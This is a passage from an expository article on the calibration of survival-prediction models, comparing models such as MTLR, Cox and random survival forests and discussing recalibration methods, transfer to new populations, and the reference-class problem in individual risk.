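| Ordinary Cox | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Random survival forest | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weibull | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Kaplan-Meier curve is missing because it gives every patient the same prediction, so patients can't be grouped by their predictions. The ordinary Cox model failed to run on the last two data sets in the next table, which have thousands of gene measurements per patient. The models other than MTLR therefore had 15 tests on those data sets instead of 20.

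| Data set | Patients | Censored | Passed by MTLR | Passed by the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | 592 | 17% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 20 |
| Glioma | 1,105 | 44% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 20 |
| Colorectal cancer | 950 | 52% | 3 of 5 | 8 of 20 |
| Several cancers, Alberta | 2,402 | 37% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 20 |
| Rectal cancer | 170 | 84% | 3 of 5 | 6 of 20 |
| Breast cancer, US | 1,095 | 86% | 2 of 5 | 5 of 20 |
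| Breast cancer, Netherlands | 295 | 73% | 2 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| Lymphoma | 240 | 43% | 5 of 5 | 8 of 15 |

MTLR passed 27 of its 40 tests, and no other model passed more than 12. But the forest passed four tests on the colorectal data, one more than MTLR, and the regularised Cox model tied with MTLR on the lymphoma data, where both passed all five.

The glioblastoma data are the brain cancer records from the earlier example of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. MTLR was the model that passed, with a statistic of 5.99, and the forest was the one that failed, with 321.44, both at the median survival time of 369.5 days. The forest's ten groups of about 59 patients added an average of 32 each to its statistic. A group with a predicted risk of 50% adds 32 if its observed risk differs from the prediction by 37 percentage points, but a group with a very high or very low predicted risk can add as much with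 a smaller error.

The forest ranked patients better than chance, with a C-index of 0.650, compared with 0.703 for MTLR. But its integrated Brier score was 0.059, worse than the 0.046 from giving every patient the Kaplan-Meier curve (MTLR scored 0.039). Haider and colleagues suspect that their forests overfitted when there were few patient characteristics, and this dataset had six.

On the Alberta data, all five models ranked patients almost equally well, with C-indexes from 0.754 to 0.758. At the 25th percentile, MTLR passed 1-calibration with a p-value of 0.25, and the other four failed with p-values below 0.01.

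### How much the passes and failures mean

Some of the passes are weak evidence of good calibration. Only 27 of the 170 rectal cancer patients died during follow-up, an average of fewer than three per group. At the earliest horizon, when even fewer had died, every model passed with a p-value above 0.99. The test could detect much smaller errors in the Alberta data, which may be why the models passed only 3 of 25 tests there.

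The D'Agostino-Nam test can reject too many correct models when many patients have been censored, which may account for some of the failures at late horizons. This is unlikely to explain the failures on the glioblastoma data, where only 17% of patients were censored and three models still failed at the 90th percentile with p-values below 0.001.

The number of tests is less of a problem. Haider and colleagues count 200 tests, or 190 without those that the ordinary Cox model couldn't run. If every model had been calibrated, about 10 tests would have failed by chance, but 125 failed. They considered a Bonferroni correction, which would lower the p-value threshold for failure to 0.00025, and say that it would benefit MTLR the most. But if we count only tests with a printed p-value of 0.000 as failures, the regularised Cox model appears to gain more, going from 12 passes to 24, while MTLR would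 go from 27 to 35 and still be clearly ahead.

Each test also pools predictions from five separately trained models, whose errors can cancel out within a group. A hospital would use a single model, so errors would not cancel this way. The researchers also chose which patient characteristics to use before splitting the data, so the patients used for testing influenced the choice. This tends to make results look better than they would be for new patients.

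Greiner, who co-wrote the study, also helped to develop MTLR, so a comparison by researchers with no stake in MTLR would be more convincing. The eight data sets also aren't fully independent, because the colorectal patients are a subset of the Alberta patients. Haider and colleagues report consistent results on 33 further public data sets.

### Testing the whole curve

The same paper also tests whole survival curves with a method called D-calibration. For each patient who died, the method takes the height of their predicted curve at the time of death. If the curves are right, these heights are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so one patient in ten dies while their curve is above 90%, another one in ten while it is between 80% and 90%, and so on. A chi-square test then checks whether the ten 10-point ranges contain equal numbers of patients.

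The regularised Cox model passed D-calibration on the glioma data (p = 0.13) but failed 1-calibration at all five horizons. On the glioblastoma data, by contrast, the Weibull model passed 1-calibration at the 50th and 75th percentiles but failed D-calibration.

The two tests can disagree because D-calibration combines deaths at all times. If half the patients always die before their predicted median survival time and the other half always die after it, together they could fill the bins evenly even though the curves are wrong for both halves. The Kaplan-Meier curve, which gives every patient the same prediction, passed D-calibration on all eight data sets, with a p-value of 1.000 each time. D-calibration alone is therefore not enough for someone who needs a five-year probability.

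Censoring makes the D-calibration test easier to pass. If a patient leaves the study when their predicted survival curve is at 25%, the method treats the curve as correct and splits that patient's count of 1 across the bins from 25% down to 0. The 20–30% bin gets 0.2 and the two lower bins get 0.4 each. A patient who leaves at the start adds 0.1 to every bin, which makes the bins look more even whatever the model predicted. On the rectal and US breast cancer data, where about 85% of patients were censored, every model passed with a p-value above 0.75.

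Simonsen and Waagepetersen (2025), in *A-calibration*, propose a test that counts only the observed deaths in each bin, rather than filling in the missing ones, and lowers the expected number to allow for patients who left. In a simulation with 1,000 patients, 20% of them censored, D-calibration rejected a correct model 1.7% of the time instead of 5%. A-calibration's rejection rate approached 5% as the samples grew.

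They also compared three models on 2,982 breast cancer patients from Rotterdam, 57% of whom were censored. The figures are averages over 5,000 random splits of the patients into training and test sets.

| Model | C-index | Calibration slope at 5 years | D-calibration p | A-calibration p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, age only | 0.578 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Weibull, all predictors | 0.662 | 1.11 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
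| Random survival forest | 0.672 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

The model based on age alone made predictions that were much too extreme at five years, yet it passed the D-calibration test and failed only the A-calibration test. The forest did best on every measure here with only about ten predictors, so the earlier study's poor results for forests don't apply to forests in general. A-calibration combines all times, though, so it can't replace a check at the horizon.

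### Hard drives and loans

In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) rebuilt three published non-medical models whose developers had reported the C-index but no calibration measure or Brier score.

One was a Cox model of hard-drive failure with a reported C-index of 0.958. The rebuilt version reached 0.9595, but more drives failed than it predicted.

| Horizon | Average predicted risk | Observed risk | Difference | ICI |
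|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.13% | 4.30% | 1.17 points | 1.77 points |
| 24 months | 8.29% | 9.63% | 1.34 points | 2.07 points |
| 36 months | 12.41% | 14.55% | 2.14 points | 2.53 points |

The difference in percentage points is largest at 36 months, but the relative error is largest at 12 months, when 37% more drives failed than predicted. Someone who used the model's predictions to stock spare drives for the first year would run short, even though the model ranks the drives almost perfectly.

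These errors are for the same drives that da Silva and Alvares used to fit the model, and errors on new drives would often be larger. They planned a test on other drives, but the model did not converge when they fitted it to the training data alone. They added the analysis after reviewers commented on the paper, so it was not one of their planned tests.

As in the original study, the data set included every failed drive but only those healthy drives that were more than seven years old, which is why no drive was censored before 36 months. This selection also means that the observed risk of 14.55% is not the failure rate of ordinary drives, so even a model perfectly calibrated on this data set would give the wrong probability for a newly bought drive.

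The model also failed the D-calibration test, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹³⁶. The bin furthest from the expected 10% was off by only 2.8 percentage points. The p-value is so small mostly because the sample had nearly 18,000 drives.

The second data set contains loans between private individuals, where the event is default and early repayment is a competing event. Treating early repayment as censoring gave a 12-month default risk of 22.2%, compared with an Aalen-Johansen estimate of 20.0%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for the safest loans and 3.9 for the riskiest. This error is in the observed risk and doesn't show whether the model's predictions were right, but anyone who checked them against the higher figure would misjudge them.

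Of two versions of the loan model, the one with the better C-index (0.656 against 0.650) had the worse integrated Brier score (0.547 against 0.481, where lower is better). Da Silva and Alvares found that two models were too few for a meaningful test of whether the measures disagree. Both Brier scores are suspiciously high. Predicting 50% for every loan scores 0.25 if the censoring weights add up to the number of loans, so either the predictions were very poor or the weights were badly off.

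### Brier scores at different horizons

The third data set follows users of question-and-answer websites, and the event is that a user stops taking part. The Brier score of one random survival forest rose from 0.163 at 12 months to 0.194 at 36 months. The score rises similarly when everyone is given the same Kaplan-Meier prediction, so the increase does not by itself show that the forest gets worse further into the future.

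| Horizon | Forest | Kaplan-Meier for everyone | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.163 | 0.189 | 13.5% |
| 24 months | 0.185 | 0.213 | 13.2% |
| 36 months | 0.194 | 0.226 | 14.5% |

The last column is the scaled Brier score, which da Silva and Alvares call skill. It hardly changes, with a difference of 1.0 percentage point between 12 and 36 months (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 2.8).

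The raw score rises because the outcome becomes harder to predict. The reference score, o(1 − o), grows from 0.09 when 10% of users have left to 0.25 when half have. The Kaplan-Meier scores in the table correspond to about 25%, 31% and 35% of users having left.

The raw score of the constant prediction falls again once more than 50% of patients have died. When 90% have died, predicting a 90% chance of death for everyone scores 0.09, the same as predicting 10% when 10% have died. A model's raw score could therefore rise and then fall over a long follow-up even if its improvement on the Kaplan-Meier curve stayed the same.

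Brier scores from different data sets are also hard to compare directly. In the study by Haider and colleagues, MTLR had an integrated Brier score of 0.012 on the US breast cancer data and 0.078 on the lymphoma data. The Kaplan-Meier scores were 0.017 and 0.109, so MTLR's score was a little under 30% lower on both.

### Recent clinical comparisons

Two recent studies of five-year breast cancer survival show how misleading it can be to compare Brier scores between studies. *Multimodal Survival Modeling and Fairness-Aware Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.059 and a calibration slope of 0.305, so its predictions were far too extreme. The study calls its calibration acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with that slope. If about 6% of patients died, predicting a 6% risk for everyone would also score about 0.06. *Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning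 Risk Scores* (2025) reports a much higher Brier score of 0.174 for a recalibrated model tested on a separate group of patients, but its slope was 0.99 and its ICI was 3.5 percentage points.

In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities*, Ghawami (2026) applied 1-calibration to neural networks that combine microscope images of tumours with genetic data. The first experiment tested predictions of survival to about 42 months in 1,004 breast cancer patients, of whom 149 died. Ghawami tested each of the five folds separately, to avoid mixing predictions from different trained models, and corrected for the number of tests.

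| Model | C-index | Folds failed |
|---|---|---|
| SurvPath | 0.669 | 4 of 5 |
| MCAT | 0.645 | 5 of 5 |
| MMP | 0.598 | 3 of 5 |

SurvPath and MCAT underestimated survival for patients whose predicted probability of surviving was 40% to 70%. A regularised Cox model using 20 genes narrowly passed the 1-calibration test, with a p-value of 0.08. A drawback of testing each fold separately is that each had only about 30 deaths, or three per group.

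To check the method, Ghawami shuffled one model's predictions among the patients. The shuffled predictions failed 1-calibration (p = 0.0001) but passed D-calibration (p = 0.80). Ghawami attributes this difference to the models' survival curves, which have only four or five steps, while D-calibration assumes smooth curves.

A second experiment covered 11 models and five types of cancer, and the models failed 154 of 275 tests. MCAT had a C-index of 0.817 on brain tumours but failed in all five folds. These models produced only risk scores, so Ghawami converted the scores to probabilities using a Kaplan-Meier baseline and assuming proportional hazards. Some of the failures may come from that conversion. The methods section describes the same conversion for MCAT and MMP in the first experiment, although the discussion treats their curves as the models' own. SurvPath's four failures are therefore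 the clearest evidence that the networks themselves are poorly calibrated.

Ghawami also found that no model had both a C-index above 0.65 and at most one failed fold, and concluded that better ranking comes with worse calibration. Another possible explanation is that a model that gives everyone a similar risk has fewer ways to fail. The model using only genetic data failed 1 fold in 25, but it ranked patients poorly.

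Sierra and colleagues compared six models for competing events on 1,936 breast cancer patients. All six had an observed-to-expected ratio close to 1 at five years. But the calibration curves showed that one neural network, DeSurv, underestimated risks in the middle of the range, and that the random survival forest tended to overestimate the highest risks, though with a lot of uncertainty. The calibration of another network, DeepHit, got worse at later horizons.

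*Comparison of the Cox proportional hazards model and Random Survival Forest algorithm* (Graf, Todd and Baksh, 2025) found the opposite error in forests in simulated clinical trials. The forests usually had a higher C-index than the Cox models, but their predicted probabilities were too close together, so they underestimated high risks and overestimated low ones. The Cox models were often better calibrated at the median survival time, and their calibration improved more clearly as the training sample grew from 100 to 400 patients.

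## Correcting miscalibrated probabilities

Some of the models that failed calibration tests in these comparisons ranked patients well. Qi, Yu and Greiner (2024), in *Conformalized Survival Distributions*, suggest that developers first find the model that ranks patients best, then use a formula to correct its probabilities. They argue that training a model for both ranking and calibration at once tends to worsen its ranking.

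### Shifting, rescaling and isotonic regression

A correction is a rule that replaces each predicted risk p with a new one, p′. We learn the rule from patients with known outcomes, preferably ones not used to fit the model.

A baseline shift multiplies every patient's odds of death, p/(1 − p), by the same number. If logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, the shift adds a constant:

logit(p′) = a + logit(p).

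We choose a so that the predicted number of deaths matches the observed number. With a Cox model, researchers can re-estimate the baseline death rate instead, which has a similar effect.

A slope correction also changes how far apart the predictions are:

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p).

A slope b below 1 moves the predictions closer together, and a slope above 1 spreads them out. Logistic regression of the outcomes on logit(p) estimates the intercept a and the slope b.

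Suppose a model predicts risks of 10%, 40% and 80% for three groups of 100 patients, and 10, 25 and 50 of them die.

| Predictions | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Predicted deaths | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 40% | 80% | 130 | 0.213 |
| After a baseline shift | 4% | 20% | 61% | 85 | 0.181 |
| After a shift and slope | 10% | 25% | 50% | 85 | 0.176 |

The baseline shift multiplies the odds by 0.38. This corrects the total but makes the first group's risk, which was correct before, too low. With a = −0.85 and b = 0.61, all three risks are correct. Real data would rarely fit the formula so exactly.

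If some patients left the study early, we can use censoring weights. For a baseline shift, *Source projection for calibrated transfer learning in survival prediction* (Cao and Tian, 2026) chooses the value of a that makes the sum of w_i · (p′_i − y_i) zero, where w_i is patient i's censoring weight and y_i is 1 if the patient died by the horizon.

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing map from predicted to observed risk that has the smallest squared error, without assuming a formula for the curve. Wherever observed risk falls as predicted risk rises, it merges the neighbouring patients and gives them all their average observed risk. For example, if four equal groups with predicted risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% have observed risks of 8%, 22%, 18% and 45%, the corrected risks are 8%, 20%, 20% and 45%.

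### What happens to ranking and the Brier score

A baseline shift does not change the order of patients at the horizon, and neither does a slope correction if b is positive. The AUC and the refinement term of the Brier score therefore stay the same. In the example with three groups, the refinement term stays at 0.176, and the corrections reduce the calibration term from 0.0375 to 0.0056 and then to zero.

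Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two patients, but it can create ties. In the example with four groups, the middle two now have the same risk, which raises the refinement term by 0.0002. If the model had ranked those groups correctly and the observed risks of 22% and 18% were due to chance, the tie loses real information. Isotonic regression can make the Brier score worse on new patients, but not on the patients used to fit it, because leaving every prediction unchanged is one of the non-decreasing maps it chooses from.

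*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) tested recalibration in simulations with known true risks and yes-or-no outcomes. The models included a form of logistic regression and three neural networks pretrained on artificial tables of data. In one scenario, a network given data on 500 patients had an average calibration error of 1.5 percentage points. Correcting its predictions with a shift and slope fitted to 100 more patients raised the error to 3.5 points.

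With 500 patients, the shift and the slope correction did not harm such models, and they helped a lot where the original predictions were poor. Isotonic regression did worst with both 100 and 500 patients. When the models already had data on 3,000 patients from the same population, a slope correction based on 500 more increased the error by up to 1.1 points. A correction adds chance error of its own, so it should be used only when it is likely to remove more error than it adds.

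### Errors that remain

All these methods give patients with the same predicted risk the same corrected risk. In the earlier example, a model predicted a 40% risk for everyone when the true risk was 60% for men and 20% for women. With equal numbers of men and women, the average prediction is already right, so the corrections would leave every prediction at 40%.

Cao and Tian found a similar problem in breast cancer. They combined 2,648 patients from SCAN-B, a Swedish cohort, with samples of 250 patients from another cohort, METABRIC. In METABRIC, four-year mortality was higher for patients whose cancer had spread to lymph nodes than for those with no affected nodes, by the amounts shown in the table.

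| | 1–3 affected nodes | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 9.7 points | 27.8 points |
| Model of both cohorts with separate baselines | 0.2 points | 16.4 points |
| Model of METABRIC patients only | 9.5 points | 28.0 points |
| Cao and Tian's method | 5.3 points | 22.5 points |

In the Swedish data, affected nodes made much less difference to mortality, and the combined model mostly reflected those data. Giving METABRIC its own baseline widened the predicted gap for four or more nodes from 12.7 to 16.4 points, but the model still assumed that affected nodes had the same effect on the odds of death in both cohorts. The model fitted to METABRIC patients alone was right on average but varied more from sample to sample than Cao and Tian's method, which lets local data change the effect of each characteristic.

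Researchers can also correct the predictions separately for each kind of patient. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) fits a different a and b for each diagnosis. Separate shifts for men and women would likewise turn the 40% predictions into 60% and 20%. But this requires enough deaths in every group, and it only works for differences that researchers know about and have recorded.

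A non-decreasing map also cannot correct a wrong ranking. In the earlier example, 30% of type A patients die in year 1 and 40% of type B patients die in year 5. A model that ranks type A as higher risk gets a slightly higher C-index. Isotonic regression on that ranking would give both types a five-year risk of 35%. Developers who plan to correct the probabilities later should therefore choose their model by the AUC at the horizon, not by the C-index.

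### Isotonic survival regression

*Isotonic Survival Regression* (Jain, Zhang and Bates, 2026) extends isotonic regression to whole survival curves when some patients are censored. The method starts from a Cox model or a deep Cox model, in which a neural network calculates the risk score. It fits this model and a model of censoring to one part of the data, then uses another part for the correction.

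For each patient in the second part and each time t, they calculate a substitute for the outcome, coded 1 for survival:

Z(t) = S(t) − sum over times u ≤ t of S(t)/(S(u)·G(u)) · (D(u) − R(u)·h(u)).

S is the predicted survival probability, G is the estimated chance of still being under follow-up, and h(u) is the predicted chance of dying at u for someone who has lived until then. D(u) is 1 if the patient dies at u, and R(u) is 1 if the patient is still under observation just before u.

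Suppose the model gives every patient an 80% chance of surviving each of two years, or 64% for both. Half of those alive after year 1 then leave the study at random.

| Patient | Substitute outcome at two years |
|---|---|
| Died in year 1 | 0 |
| Left after year 1 | 0.8 |
| Died in year 2 | −0.8 |
| Alive after two years | 1.2 |

If the true chance of surviving year 2 is 60% instead of 80%, the average for patients who stayed is 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.4. The average for those who left is 0.8, so the average for everyone who survived year 1 is 0.6, which is correct even though the model was wrong. The average is also correct if the model is right and the estimate of G is wrong. Statisticians call this property double robustness.

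The last step replaces these noisy values with the closest set of survival probabilities that never rise with time or with the risk score.

The method assumes that censoring and death times are independent given the patient's characteristics. The corrected curves approach the true ones if, in addition, patients with higher scores never have better survival at any time, and either the survival model or the censoring model approaches the truth as the data grow. Types A and B break the assumption about scores, because A has worse survival at one year and B has worse survival at five years. Jain and colleagues prove that the corrected probabilities become calibrated at every time even when this assumption fails. In practice, this guarantee depends mostly on the censoring model, since a survival model that was already right wouldn't need correcting.

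The method was tested on about 10,000 cancer patients, using two deep Cox models to predict how long they would live without their disease getting worse. One model used pathology reports and the other used gene activity. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the observed and ideal distributions of the values checked by D-calibration.

| Correction | Calibration error, reports | Calibration error, genes |
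|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 0.037 |
| Conformalised survival distributions | 0.072 | 0.048 |
| Isotonic, weighted deaths only | 0.076 | 0.070 |
| Isotonic, doubly robust | 0.054 | 0.035 |

The simpler isotonic version gives censoring weights to observed deaths and leaves out all other patients, even someone last seen alive at six years, whose five-year outcome is known. Leaving out these known survivors may help explain why it did worse than no correction.

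The doubly robust version reduced the integrated Brier score by only 0.002 for each model, from 0.184 to 0.182 for one and from 0.154 to 0.152 for the other. Jain and colleagues report no calibration results at a fixed time, so we don't know how much the five-year probabilities improved.

### Moving survival times, or penalising errors in training

Qi and colleagues' method, conformalised survival distributions, adjusts the times on each patient's predicted survival curve. If only 30% of patients outlive their predicted median survival time, the method moves every patient's median earlier by the same amount, so that half of the patients outlive theirs. It repeats this for other percentiles. For each censored patient, it draws 1,000 possible times of death from the Kaplan-Meier curve.

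Qi and colleagues compared seven types of model with and without the correction on 11 data sets. One model failed to run on one data set, which left 76 comparisons. The correction reduced the error in D-calibration in 68 of them, and the reduction was statistically significant in 35. The C-index stayed the same in 60 comparisons and never changed significantly.

Their closest measure to fixed-horizon calibration tests only mean calibration, because it compares the average predicted curve with the Kaplan-Meier curve for all patients. It improved in 56 comparisons and got worse in 20.

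They calculated the C-index from predicted median times, whose order the method preserves, but the order of five-year probabilities can change. For example, if the correction moves every percentile one year earlier, a patient's new five-year survival probability is their old six-year one. Two patients whose survival curves cross between five and six years would then swap order. This can't happen with a Cox model, because its curves never cross.

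An older approach corrects the model during training. Goldstein, Han and colleagues (2021), in *X-CAL*, add a penalty to the usual training objective:

loss = −log-likelihood + λ · sum over bins of (share of patients in the bin − width of the bin)².

The bins are the same as in D-calibration, but they are approximated smoothly so that the model can be trained. A larger λ gives calibration more weight. In one experiment, images of handwritten digits were assigned artificial survival times, and a neural network was trained to predict those times.

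| λ | D-calibration error | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.392 | 0.902 |
| 1 | 0.074 | 0.873 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.794 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.696 |

The C-index fell much less for a different type of model, from 0.945 to 0.919 at λ = 100, while the error fell from 0.018 to 0.0005. But when Qi and colleagues applied the penalty to real data, the C-index dropped to about 0.5 on two data sets. This is probably because giving everyone the Kaplan-Meier curve satisfies D-calibration, so a heavy penalty can push a model towards it. Goldstein and colleagues don't give results for a fixed horizon in these experiments either.

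### Using a model in a new population

A correction applies to the population that supplied the outcomes. In the example of men and women, patients given a risk of 40% would have an observed risk of 52% in a hospital where 80% of them are men, although no individual patient's risk has changed. New treatments can also make a correction out of date by lowering the true risks.

Joshi, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Survival Prediction in Early-Stage Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, trained a random survival forest on 13,260 US patients and tested it on 505 in China. The C-index was 0.740 in the US and 0.782 in China. But the model predicted an average five-year risk of death of 22.9% for the Chinese patients, and only 9.1% were recorded as having died. After a slope correction, the average prediction was also 9.1%.

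Joshi and colleagues conclude that the correction fully removes the bias. But they fitted and checked it on the same patients, so the totals were bound to match. Their target of 9.1% also seems too low, probably because it counts patients who left early as alive. Their Kaplan-Meier estimate of the five-year risk is 10.5%.

In Ebrahim's analysis of a stroke trial, 80% of the patients used to develop the models died or became dependent on others, compared with 55% of those used to test them. A slope correction based on the outcomes of 500 local patients reduced the average calibration error from 20–22 percentage points to about 2.

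Sometimes a baseline shift is enough. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* tested a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy on 100 new patients. The AUC barely changed (0.708 before, 0.718 after) and the slope was 1.13, but the odds of the condition were about a third of those predicted. By contrast, the Chinese model of heart and metabolic diseases had a slope of 0.67 in American patients. *A Cross‐Nationally Validated Nomogram for Cardiometabolic Multimorbidity in Overweight/Obese Older Adults* reports that a baseline shift corrected its observed-to-expected ratio from 1.51 to 1.00. The predictions were still too extreme because a shift can't change the slope.

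Other models need little or no correction. *Evaluating a Glioma Transcriptomic Signature Against a Clinical Reference Model* tested a brain tumour model in a new cohort without changing its baseline. The average error at three years was 4.5 percentage points, slightly less than in the patients used to develop the model.

Updating a model with a small local sample can make its predictions worse. With 100 METABRIC patients, of whom about 11 had died by three years, Cao and Tian's updated model had a worse three-year Brier score than the unchanged Swedish model (0.103 against 0.100). With 250 patients, the updated model was better at three, four and five years.

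### Is ranking the hard part?

Some evidence supports ranking patients first and correcting their probabilities later. *Calibrated Transfer Learning for Survival Prediction and Treatment Inference* took a risk score learned from 143 patients in one lung cancer trial and adapted it to 100 patients from another. In other patients from the second trial, the adapted model had a calibration slope of 0.97 and an integrated Brier score of 0.204, compared with 0.46 and 0.221 for an ordinary Cox model fitted to the same 100 patients. But the method could also revise the effects of individual characteristics, which goes beyond correcting a finished probability.

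Correcting the probabilities works best when patients with the same score share the same error and there have been enough deaths among them to measure it. Recent patients are hard to use for correcting a five-year probability because they haven't yet been followed for five years. A hospital can rank its patients using a large study from elsewhere, but it has to wait for their outcomes to find out whether the probabilities are right.

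## What calibration in a group tells one patient

One patient's outcome can't show whether a predicted 70% chance of living five years was right. A patient whose true chance is 90% is only about 1.3 times as likely to survive as one whose true chance is 70%. We could tell the two chances apart if we had a thousand copies of the patient, because about 900 would survive at 90% and about 700 at 70%, but we observe only one patient. Predicting a range instead of a single number doesn't solve this problem. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) notes that, outside simulations, we generally can't check whether such a range contains the patient's true risk.

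Calibration checks use other patients in place of the copies, so what they tell this patient depends on how alike those patients are.

### A calibrated probability that fits nobody

Suppose that 100 patients each have a 90% chance of surviving five years and another 100 each have a 50% chance. A model gives all 200 a survival probability of 70%. On average, 90 of the first hundred and 50 of the second survive, which makes 140 out of 200, or 70%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but no patient has a 70% chance of surviving. If a harsh treatment is worthwhile only for patients with a chance below 60%, a doctor who relies on the model will give it to nobody, although half the patients should have it.

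Neither 1-calibration nor recalibration reveals the problem, as with the earlier model that gave men and women the same 40% risk. The Brier score doesn't reveal it either, because its expected value is 0.21, the same as if every patient really had a 70% chance.

The error can be seen only by comparing the model with a better one. Predictions of 90% and 50% would have an expected Brier score of 0.17, which is 0.04 lower. That difference is the square of the 20-point error, and it comes entirely from the refinement term.

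### The reference-class problem

Suppose a blood marker distinguishes the two kinds of patient. For a patient who has the marker, the model that ignores it predicts a 70% chance of survival, and a model that uses it predicts 90%. Both models are calibrated. A further test might separate patients with the marker into those with a 98% chance and those with an 82% chance, in which case none of them would have a 90% chance either.

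To give a single event a probability, we have to place it in a class of similar events, but it belongs to many classes with different frequencies. This difficulty is called the reference-class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1949 description of it.

Sometimes neither class is more detailed than the other. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a student called Karl who is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ.

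The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87% because she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene. Dawid believes the figure came from a testing company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes. The figure described a group, and Dawid asks whether she or her doctors were right to treat it as her own risk.

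### Does an individual probability exist?

Dawid divides theories of probability into those that start from groups and those that start from individuals. If probability is a frequency in a group, it applies to one patient only if all the patients in the group are identical in every relevant way, which real patients never are.

Another view is that a probability is a personal judgement, expressed as the odds at which someone would bet. A doctor who has no reason to distinguish a patient from the others in a group can use the group's frequency as the patient's probability. But the doctor usually knows something that sets the patient apart.

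A third view is that each patient has an objective chance of dying, much as arsenic has a tendency to poison. Dawid objects that this gives little guidance on how to find the number. There is little evidence that the probability settles down as we take more characteristics into account, and such evidence would be hard to collect because the group of matching patients shrinks until only one is left. With enough detail, the probability might even become 0 or 100%.

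Dawid then reverses the approach, starting with forecasts for individuals and testing them on groups. Suppose two forecasters have the same information, and both are calibrated in every group that anyone could pick out using that information. Dawid shows that their forecasts must then agree in the long run. So there is a right forecast for each patient, but it depends on what is known. In the example, 70% is the only forecast that passes if nobody has measured the marker, and 90% and 50% are the only ones that pass if everyone has.

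This result holds only for an endless series of patients, so a forecaster could give one patient any probability and still pass. Also, no general method is sure to produce forecasts that pass.

Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist, but that we can still have limited confidence in a forecaster whose past predictions matched the outcomes. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, also hold that truly individual risks don't exist, because of the reference-class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* treats probabilities as something we construct, and argues that the reference-class problem is a problem only for theories in which each event has a single true probability.

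A patient doesn't need to settle this dispute to choose between the two figures. On Dawid's account, 90% is better than 70% for a patient with the marker because it uses more of the information about them, whether or not it is their "true" chance.

### Why calibration is necessary but not enough

If only half of the patients who get a prediction of 70% survive, the prediction is misleading on any of these views, so calibration is necessary. It isn't sufficient, as Dawid shows with the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain there is calibrated. A forecaster who gives 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day is also calibrated, but has far better refinement and is far more useful.

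Adding characteristics can improve refinement, but it makes calibration harder to achieve and to check, because fewer past patients match the new one. Dawid thinks it can be worth leaving out some information to get probabilities that we can test.

### Calibration within subgroups

A stricter test checks calibration within subgroups. The forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is badly wrong on odd-numbered days, when it always rains. Similarly, checking only the patients with the marker would show that 90% survived when the model predicted 70%.

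Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, turned this idea into a formal requirement called multicalibration. We first choose a collection of groups, such as women, smokers and people over 70, which may overlap. A model is multicalibrated if, for every group in the collection and every predicted risk v,

|P(death by t\* | predicted risk = v, patient in the group) − v| ≤ α,

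where α is the largest error we will accept. The full definition allows exceptions for very small sets of patients.

To achieve this, their method looks for a group in which some predicted value is too high or too low, corrects those predictions, and repeats the search until no such group is left. In the example, it would raise the prediction from 70% to 90% for patients with the marker and lower it to 50% for the others. They prove that multicalibration need not make predictions less accurate, as measured by the squared distance from the true risks.

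The guarantee is still about averages. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, it means that among patients with her predicted risk, the predictions are right on average for women, for smokers and for people over 70. They may be wrong on average for women over 70 who smoke, unless that group is also in the collection. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) makes the related criticism that multicalibration can miss groups that nobody thought to specify.

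We can't include every possible group because, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out, that would essentially require perfect predictions, which a small sample can't provide. Suppose we divide 10,000 patients with a survival probability of 70% by yes-or-no characteristics, each of which splits every group in half.

| Characteristics | Groups | Patients in each | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
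| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | ±1 point |
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 | ±3 points |
| 5 | 32 | about 310 | ±5 points |
| 7 | 128 | about 80 | ±10 points |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10 | ±29 points |

With ten characteristics, the check could hardly tell a 70% chance from a 50% one.

Multicalibration needs less data than this because it checks the chosen groups without requiring every combination of them to be right. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of patients needed to learn a model with an average calibration error of at most ε grows roughly as 1/ε² for ordinary calibration and 1/ε³ for multicalibration. Halving the error takes about four times as many patients for ordinary calibration and eight times as many for multicalibration. The 1/ε³ rate is for the hardest cases, with collections of groups that can grow as ε shrinks. With a small fixed collection, the rate is again roughly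 1/ε².

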